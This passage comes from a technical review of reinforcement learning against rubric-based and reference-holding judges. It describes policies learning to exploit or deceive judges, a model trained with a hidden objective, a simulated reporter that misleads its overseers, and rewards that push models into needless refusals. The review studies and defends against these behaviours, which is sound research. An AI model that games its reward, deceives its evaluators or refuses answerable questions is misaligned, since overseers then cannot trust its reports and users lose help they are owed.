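On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.875 on average, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. With the threshold set to flag 1% of records from outside the training data, it identified about 47% of the training records. It still scored between 0.66 and 0.85 when the attacker could see only the student's text and not its probabilities.

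The attacker has the answer from the start, so this doesn't show that anyone could extract a hidden one. A simpler attack, which measured the probability the student assigned to the reference answer, scored only 0.50 to 0.56, so the students don't seem to have learned to recite the answers. Some of the trace may come from practice on the training questions rather than from the hidden answers, since the student hadn't practised on the other questions. Training on the same questions with swapped references would separate the two effects. Lu and colleagues also didn't run the attack on a policy trained with scores alone, so their results don't show how much more a teacher leaks than a judge.

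For the one student compared, self-distillation left a weaker trace than distillation from a larger teacher. The attack score rose from 0.594 after 25 training steps to 0.699 after 100 with self-distillation, and from 0.726 to 0.877 with the larger teacher. Each run used only 512 problems in batches of 32, so the student had seen each problem about six times by step 100. Training on a larger dataset with fewer repetitions might leak less.

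Limiting each record's influence on the updates and adding random noise reduced the attack to chance for the student tested with this defence, but also removed much of the benefit of training. The gain in mathematics fell from 5.0 points to 1.7, and the gain on medical questions from 4.0 points to almost nothing.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in the messages of agents they trained for customer service and travel planning. The hidden material came from a stronger model's successful attempts at the same tasks. A program searched the messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". These words became more common during training when the model could see the hidden material, but not when the researchers tested the model without it.

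That result is partly reassuring, but the program counted only telltale words, so it would have missed an agent that repeated an order number from the hidden material without mentioning a hint.

The agents did improve on tasks that weren't in the training data. An agent with eight billion parameters completed 23.6% of new travel-planning tasks before training, 27.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and 37.5% with self-distillation added. Another method updated the model only as the teacher, training it on its own attempts with the hidden material in its prompt. Its success rate *without* the material still rose to 44.1%, because teacher and student share parameters. Withholding material from the policy's prompt therefore gives little protection if the developer trains the same parameters on prompts that include it.

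### Using the rubric without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues use this kind of transfer to replace the judge. They give the rubric to a frozen copy of the policy, which acts as the teacher, and train the policy to match the teacher's token probabilities. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, medical answers satisfied 33% of the rubric when the model could not see it and 78% when it could.

This self-distillation method and GRPO produced almost the same average gains across four models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge. In medicine, self-distillation gained 6.1 points and GRPO gained 5.9. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical run and 1.6 million for the science run, while self-distillation needed none. Most configurations were run only once, so differences of less than a point mean little.

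Much of the benefit of seeing the rubric didn't carry over to the student. On new RubricHub prompts in medicine, students' gains from training were about 20% of the teacher's gain from seeing the rubric. In science, they were about 11%. These shares are rough because the untrained models' scores differ between the two measurements. Some loss is unavoidable, because the student can't know what an unseen rubric requires.

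A rubric also seems to work better than a finished answer as hidden material for a teacher. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the teacher an answer that the model had written while seeing the rubric, the students scored two to three points lower. Wang and colleagues got better research plans from a teacher that read the rubric than from one that read the reference answer. An answer shows only one way to meet the criteria, and the student may copy details that don't matter.

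The teacher can still leak the hidden material in unhelpful ways. Teacher models that reason before answering sometimes mentioned the rubric in their reasoning, even when told not to, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities would learn to refer to a rubric it can't see. Rezaei and colleagues trained the student only on the final answer, which raised scores by two to four points. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a small student's score peaked after about 200 steps of self-distillation and then declined. They attribute the decline to overfitting to the hidden material.

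Removing the judge reduced the padding and false claims that rubric rewards can encourage. Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to check the factual claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to HealthBench questions.

| Training | Claims per response | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| Self-distillation with the rubric | 25.8 | 35.1% |

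That is roughly 17 false claims per response after GRPO and nine after self-distillation. The policy trained with GRPO became wordier, and a larger share of its claims were false.

Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they applied GRPO after self-distillation. Judges preferred the resulting plans to the untrained model's for novelty in 80.0% of comparisons, up from 63.2% after self-distillation alone, but their preference rate for scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. They attribute the drop partly to longer responses written to match more rubric items.

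GRPO can outperform self-distillation when the judge is better. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO reached 39.2% on science, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation, and the two were almost equal in medicine. GRPO's responses were still longer, at about 1,200 tokens in both subjects, compared with 900 in science and 700 in medicine for self-distillation.

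## Tests that separate competence from memorised content and judge-pleasing

Suppose a judge with the lab's report gives a policy full credit for its answer about a battery's capacity in the cold. The policy may have learned enough about batteries to work out the answer, memorised the report, or learned to write in a way this judge accepts whether or not the answer is right. All three earn the same reward, so a rising reward can't be used to tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

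### Why training doesn't settle it

GRPO updates the policy using only its responses and their rewards. If a well-reasoned answer and an empty one in a layout the judge scores highly both earn 0.85, they get the same advantage, and training makes both more likely. Judge-pleasing can even earn more than competence when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, a policy that is always correct earns 0.95 on average, while a policy that always writes what the judge will accept earns 1.

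Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem. In their example for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

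- The *direct translator* answers from the system's own internal picture of the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training case, so their training loss is identical. They disagree when a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, only the human simulator reproduces their mistakes, so training favours it.

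One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary with the state without being any more honest.

A grounded judge is better placed than the people labelling the vault videos because it has evidence about the answer. Developers can also collect new references and check whether the policy still does well, whereas nobody in the vault example can label the hard cases. Hidden references therefore make the problem easier to solve, but developers still need tests outside the training setup.

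Removing a list of known tricks may not be enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic on documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, which score responses during training. One error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in its prompt. The setup was artificial because the model had been told about the errors, but it shows that judge-pleasing can generalise, so a test that covers only exploits seen in training could miss others.

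### Benchmarks can rise without an informative reward

Random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score even on a benchmark that uses fixed answers instead of a judge. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
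|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds for every response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues trace this to GRPO's cap on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the cap is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.90, the cap can stop a decrease at 0.72 but never stops an increase, because a 20% increase would take the probability above 1. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

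One likely habit of this model was to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. At those rates, raising the share to 90% would have lifted the score only from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so something else must have improved too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different account, in which capped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probabilities.

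Uninformative rewards made some Llama and OLMo models worse, so their effect depends on the model family. It also depends on the stage of pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), early OLMo checkpoints barely improved with either random or correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and in the middle stage of training some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. A run with random rewards can therefore show how much a policy could improve without feedback on correctness. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including uninformative rewards as a control.

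A control with uninformative rewards matters less for the Los Alamos run than for some others. Its policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did not benefit from uninformative rewards in these experiments, so they probably don't explain its gains on public tests. The control would be more useful for Meta's main policy and all of Scale AI's, which came from the Qwen family.

### New documents

Questions written after the policy's training data ended can show how much a gain depends on memory. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which is newer than the model's data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Part of the gain on the older questions may therefore have come from memory. But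 the newer questions could also be harder for this model. Each edition has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is fewer than two questions.

The content has to be new as well as the publication date, because a new report on an old battery may repeat figures that have been online for years.

Splitting by document tests for content that the policy picked up during reinforcement learning. The developer writes new questions about the training documents and compares the policy's gain on them with its gain on questions about other documents:

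memorised part = gain on training documents − gain on other documents

Suppose training raises the score from 26% to 72% on the training documents and from 26% to 60% on documents not used in training. Then 12 of the 46 points gained on the training documents depend on having trained on them. The calculation uses gains instead of final scores because one set of questions may be easier.

Splitting documents into training and test sets can't rule out memory from pretraining, since the policy may have read both sets during pretraining. It also misses memorised content that documents in both sets share. Neither kind of test separates competence from judge-pleasing, which carries over to any document.

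### Other ways to score the answers

For short answers, a program can check for an exact match with the reference, as Zhou's hidden-anchor audit did. The policy then has no judge to persuade, but a memorised answer still passes. Formatting can also affect the score. Gupta and Joshi report that changing the method used to extract answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. The format reward in the table above shows how much a policy may gain from formatting.

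Longer answers need a judge, but the developer can change their wording before the judge scores them. Su's reformatting test added headings to see whether they raised the score. A developer can also have a model rephrase the trained policy's responses and check whether the reward gain remains. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a model that scored each reasoning step lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased. Some of the loss could come from real content that the rephrasing removed, so the developer also needs to rephrase the untrained policy's responses for comparison.

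A second judge can expose habits that only the training judge overrates. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes. A standard formula for n equally correlated votes is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

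A second judge can be useful without being more accurate than the training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against experts, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, where 100 means perfect agreement, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. So the panel's main advantage was probably that the policy hadn't trained against it. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel isn't necessarily right.

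A policy can learn to deceive a judge it never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a strong judge label examples for training smaller judges, then used the smaller judges to train policies at Meta. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the small judges rose while their scores from the strong judge fell, which is the pattern a second judge should reveal. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the strong judge's scores rose too, but the researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to deceive both judges.

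The small judges had learned from the strong judge's reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of these policies also scored very well on a public benchmark with a different judge. None of these judges had a hidden reference for the prompts, and having one might have made them harder to deceive. Even so, falling scores from a second judge are good evidence of a problem, but rising scores are weaker evidence that there is none, so someone also has to read the responses.

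Human experts are harder to fool with tricks aimed at language models, so their preference for the trained plans in the Meta study is important evidence. But people can still fall for a persuasive wrong answer, especially if they can't check it against the source. They also can't tell whether a policy recalled a correct answer or worked it out.

An outside benchmark that uses rubrics can share the flaws of the training rubrics. HealthBench supported the panel's verdict on the weak training judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of HealthBench's rubric weight also goes to criteria that are met by including something. A policy could therefore score well on both the training rubrics and HealthBench by adding content to cover more criteria.

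### Swapped references

A control run with swapped references tests whether a gain depends on what the references contain. The developer trains two copies of a policy on the same prompts, giving the judge the right reference for each prompt in one run and a reference from a different prompt in the other. If both copies improve equally, the gain came from something other than the references' content, such as longer answers or a layout that the judge scores highly. If only the copy trained with the right references improves, the content mattered, although the policy may have memorised it.

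Swapping references between similar questions keeps some rewards above zero. If the judge marks an answer about batteries against a page on bridges, almost every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing from GRPO, even if it could have gained from a better layout.

The most direct evidence comes from self-distillation, where a teacher rather than a judge holds the reference. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B with teachers that had the correct solution, a solution to a different problem, or no solution. They also varied whether the teacher ran in the model's reasoning mode, while the student always answered without it. The table gives average scores over four tests for each training subject.

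| Teacher's mode | Teacher's reference | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Reasoning off | Right solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Reasoning off | Another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Reasoning on | Right solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning on | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

In mathematics, training with a solution to a different problem produced a better student than training with the correct solution. With reasoning on, leaving out the reference made almost no difference. Results for smaller models were more mixed. With reasoning on, the correct solution helped models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on some mathematics tests, but the smallest model did better on science without it. Each version had only one training run.

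*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation. A teacher that has the solution needs less exploration, so it gives a lower probability to words like "wait". When He, Li and colleagues trained students to match such a teacher closely, the students wrote shorter answers and did worse. A common version of the method limits how much each token can contribute to the training loss. With this limit, students moved away from the teacher, reasoned for longer and improved.

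An experiment tested the explanation by training students to move away from the teacher. If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the basic version sets a target proportional to p²/q. For example, if the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the target for "wait" is 0.38 after scaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, so the student learns to reconsider more often. The table shows the scores on AIME 2024.

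| Model | Before training | Right solutions | Other problems' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 67.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.5% | 73.8% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain did not depend on having the right solution, though the test has only 30 questions and the difference for Qwen3-4B equals two questions. Reasoning grew longer as scores improved, until responses reached the length limit and were cut off.

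In other experiments, the reference sometimes helped slightly. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with several kinds of reference. The student gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when it had a wrong answer, 2.4 with only the right answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference. In another model family, complete reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training.

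More detail doesn't reliably help either. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with labels of about 18 tokens that gave only the problem type. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 1.2 points higher with the labels than with full solutions, and one with 8 billion scored 0.6 points higher. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly better with full solutions.

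These results undercut the assumption that a policy improves because hidden material has taught it something. But they come mostly from mathematics, where the policy can in principle work out the answer from the problem. Longer reasoning would not produce the capacity figure in a battery report the policy has not seen. For facts like that, swapping references should do more harm, and a judge would credit the wrong figure.

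Developers can also use this approach to compare rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the source of the rubrics and kept the starting model, algorithm and form of reward the same. Training on the benchmark's own criteria did not guarantee the best benchmark scores. If the policies had learned only to satisfy criteria, training on those criteria should have given them an advantage.

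### The self-internalisation gap

The exploitation rate requires a panel of leading models to check the training judge's credit. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. It compares the policy with and without the rubric in its prompt. The policy first writes K responses to each of N test prompts with the rubric visible. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with and without the rubric:

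Δ = (1 / NK) Σ [ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, R)]

Here o is a response, x is the prompt, R is the rubric, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The average covers 300 prompts, with ten responses to each. Suppose ℓ for a response is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The response contributes −0.3 to the average, so each token is typically about 26% less likely without the rubric. If training raises the first figure to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the contribution shrinks to −0.1. A value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

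In the four main runs, the gap Δ correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise during training will correlate somewhat, so comparing when they peak is more informative. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did.

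A developer can therefore stop training when Δ stops rising. In the medical runs with the weak judge and three policy sizes, choosing the version with the highest Δ lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward compared with the best version, while choosing by training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Choosing by Δ worked well in these runs, but the possible loss was small.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for the narrowing gap. The panel's scores for responses written with the rubric visible stayed high throughout, so the gap didn't narrow because the policy got worse at using a visible rubric. Longer responses don't explain the narrowing either, because responses grew most with the weak judge, where the gap stopped narrowing.

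However, the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, which is not the same as competence. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet the panel mostly preferred the untrained policy's responses when it judged without the rubric. The panel scores that correlate closely with the gap also use the rubric, so the correlation can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things.

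Measuring the gap is more useful on new prompts than on training prompts, where the gap would also narrow if the policy had memorised those prompts' rubrics. A further check would be to measure the gap with rubrics from other prompts. If it narrowed just as much, the policy would have learned what rubrics usually ask for rather than what each question needs.

### What each test can exclude

Exact matching on questions about documents newer than the policy's training data is the strongest simple test, because it addresses both memorised content and judge-pleasing. It works only for short answers, and the policy can still guess some of them. Experts can score longer answers about new documents. The table shows the result to expect from each test if a single explanation accounts for the whole gain.

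| Test | Competence | Memorised content | Judge-pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on documents not used in training | Gain remains | Gain disappears, unless the policy read them in pretraining | Gain remains |
| Questions on documents newer than the policy's data | Gain remains | Gain disappears, if the content is also new | Gain remains |
| Second judge | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks, unless the judges share a weakness |
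| Exact matching | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears, apart from formatting effects |
| Human experts | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks, unless the responses also persuade people |
| Outside benchmark with fixed answers | Gain remains if the benchmark tests the same skill | Gain disappears, unless the policy memorised the benchmark | Gain disappears, apart from formatting effects |
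| Training with random rewards | Gain disappears, unless the policy already had the skill | Gain disappears, unless pretraining supplied the content | Gain disappears, unless the habit was already common |
| Training with swapped references | Gain shrinks, unless the policy already had the skill | Gain shrinks, unless pretraining supplied the content | Gain mostly remains |
| Self-internalisation gap on new prompts | Gap narrows if the rubric is good | Little change | Gap stalls if the judge is at fault, but narrows if the rubric is |

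## Safeguards in the reward and during training

Safeguards can act against judge-pleasing before a developer has paid for a whole training run. They can repair the rubric before training, change what earns reward, or change the scoring as training goes on. Researchers tested several of them on judges without a hidden reference, so it isn't always clear how much they would help a judge that has one.

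### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give a simple example of a gap in a rubric. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the name of the capital misses the error. Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such answers before training and repairs the rubric:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question.
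2. An attacker model reads the rubric, writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and names the answer's defect.
3. A verifier scores the answer. If it passes every criterion, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria survive.
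5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

On nine sets of paired responses, the better response scored higher 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best rival method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieves little unless the model has a concrete answer to test the rubric on.

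Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 questions. The table shows how often, after correcting for length, a judge preferred each policy's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions.

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
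| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor beats the best rival by 0.3 to 1.5 points, a lead that a second training run might reverse. Its lead over the original rubrics is more convincing for the two Qwen2.5 models. The researchers didn't compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's as training went on, and they describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect.

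RubricArmor doesn't use a hidden reference, so its quality judge has to recognise defects from its own knowledge. It can catch a claim that Paris is in Asia, but probably not a wrong capacity figure for one battery cell. A developer who has the test report could show it to the quality judge. This seems an obvious extension, but the study doesn't test it. The method needs several model calls per round for each question, but it runs only once, before training. The repairs address only gaps in the rubric, so a developer needs something like the exposure audit of Lyu and colleagues to find errors in the judge.

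### Reading the exploit in a prompt

An attacker model finds only the exploits it tries. Reinforcement learning can find others, but it stores them in billions of parameters that nobody can read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) optimises a system prompt instead of the model's parameters, so a developer can read what the reward encourages.

An existing method called GEPA optimizes the prompt. A model answers a batch of tasks using the current prompt, then a stronger model rewrites the prompt after reading the answers and their rewards. If the new prompt gets higher rewards on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from the candidates that do best on at least one validation task, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

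The researchers built three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by following the hint. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. In the third, the model was asked to list weaknesses in its own solution to a word puzzle, which could lead the judge to mark the solution down.

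When the optimised prompts caused frequent hacking, they usually described the strategy in plain language. Policies that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning described them less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the hacking instructions from the prompts reduced hacking and raised the true reward, but lowered the flawed reward.

Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as GEPA did, so the audit takes little compute compared with a full run. But a prompt that contains no exploits doesn't prove that the reward is sound. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so the search may miss exploits that training would find. The stronger models also seemed less likely to suggest exploits until the researchers asked for them. If the model already misbehaves without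 being told to, the misbehavior may not appear in the prompt. The experiments used a single model to carry out the tasks and covered only exploits that need no step-by-step reasoning.

A prompt optimised against a hidden rubric might tell the model to add a disclaimer to every answer or to list every related condition. It might also contain particular figures inferred from repeated scores, so a reader could see in the prompt a leak from the rubric that is hard to see in a model's parameters.

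### Paying only when nothing is contradicted

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose the binary retrieval-augmented reward to penalise the false claims that rubrics miss. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each prompt by searching with a reference response. For each of the policy's responses, a program retrieves the eight most relevant passages from those pages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with the passages. The response earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

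The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. VeriScore is a reward that splits the response into claims and scores it by the share that the documents support. The last column is the average over ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval.

| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
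| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy dropped mostly false claims. The policy trained with VeriScore lost much more on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues found that this policy could raise its score with irrelevant facts or trivially true general statements.

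The binary reward also favors saying less. If a claim has probability p of causing no contradiction, adding it multiplies the expected reward by p, so adding a claim can never raise the reward, and a response with no claims earns 1. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, one experiment produced overly short, uninformative answers, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used the lower value without this problem, so each model may need its own setting. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, which partly protects the skill scores in the table.

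Finding no contradiction is weaker evidence for a claim than finding support. If the retrieved passages don't mention a battery cell, a made-up capacity figure for that cell passes. The reward works best when the reference covers most of what a policy is likely to say. Checking the whole response at once was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

### Credit for abstaining

After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a dataset that covers many obscure facts. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions. Correct answers, calculated from the published rates, fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

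That reward pays as much for "I don't know" as for a right answer. Other rewards set a lower credit. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common scheme that pays +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%. It proposes a credit that depends on the share p̂ of the group's attempted answers that are correct:

credit for abstaining = (1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂

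An attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better only when p̂ is below 0.5. The changing credit doubles the difference in average reward between the two choices but doesn't move the threshold.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for agents that search for answers. It estimates the agent's accuracy on each question before training, gives less reward for refusing questions the agent can probably answer, and adjusts the reward if the agent starts to refuse too often or too rarely.

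The main risk is that the policy gives up on questions it could answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, accuracy on them dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and performance on unanswerable questions still remained strong.

Lowering the credit for abstaining may not reduce needless refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) says the credit effectively controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But *KARL* (2026) points out that in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, any credit above the reward for a wrong answer gives abstentions a positive advantage. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and earn 0, and two abstain. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage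 of 1.73 whether the credit is 0.1 or 0.9. The size of the credit matters only if the group contains a right answer. Once all eight responses abstain, learning on that question stops, even if the policy could have found a right answer.

### Hiding criteria at random

When the same criteria earn reward at every step, a policy can keep gaining reward from a trick that satisfies one of them. Some criteria are easy to satisfy with a trick. For a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury, one medical rubric required two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks a less reliable source of reward. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric, leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. It scores all responses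 to a prompt in that step on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to other benchmarks every 20 steps. They define overclaiming as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter model. Scores come from the stronger judge, and the last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

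| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late score | Late overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

In medicine, dropout barely changed the best scores but reduced the decline after the peak. A developer who could stop at the peak would score higher without dropout (31.2%) than by training past the peak with it (30.1%), and the difference is larger in science. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop. A lot of hacking remains even with dropout. At step 600 in medicine with 50% dropout, the training judge credited 87.1% of criteria, and the stronger judge rejected more than two-fifths of that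 credit.

One theoretical reason for the modest effect is that dropout, averaged over many random selections, changes only the scale of a response's advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. Responses that depend on one criterion get a noisier signal, which may slow the spread of a trick, but training still rewards the trick on average.

The medical results are also uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the four-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another. The same model scored 23.2% without dropout, so the apparent three-point gain disappeared in the second run. The gains in science were larger and appeared at all three model sizes.

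Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons the researchers chose to report. In the setting with two runs of each kind, ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair.

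Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge and only a small change to the reward code. But dropping too many criteria removes ones that matter, and the medical score was lower with 60% dropout than with none. Random selection can also omit the criterion that requires a response to tell a patient to seek emergency care. The researchers mention that a developer could exempt some criteria from dropout, but they did not test this.

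### Rubrics that change with the policy

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, so the rubric can cover new exploits, whereas dropout only varies which existing criteria count. A model compares pairs of responses (eight pairs in the main experiments) and turns their differences into new criteria. If the policy starts to pad its answers, a comparison with a more concise answer could produce a criterion against padding.

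Qwen2.5-7B trained this way did better than when trained with fixed human-written rubrics or a single overall score from a judge. The test used a fixed set of rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, so the policy wasn't simply satisfying criteria it had trained on. The method requires extra comparisons throughout training. New criteria also make rewards from different stages hard to compare, so a developer needs a fixed test to see whether the policy is improving.

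*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for an agent that writes research reports. The agent's system prompt requires it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and to attach the identifier of each search result to the exact words that result supports.

When the reference is hidden from the policy, the model that writes new criteria should still have access to it, as the judge does. Otherwise it may write criteria that reward whatever sounds better, and the rubric will drift away from the evidence.

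### A critic that attacks the answer

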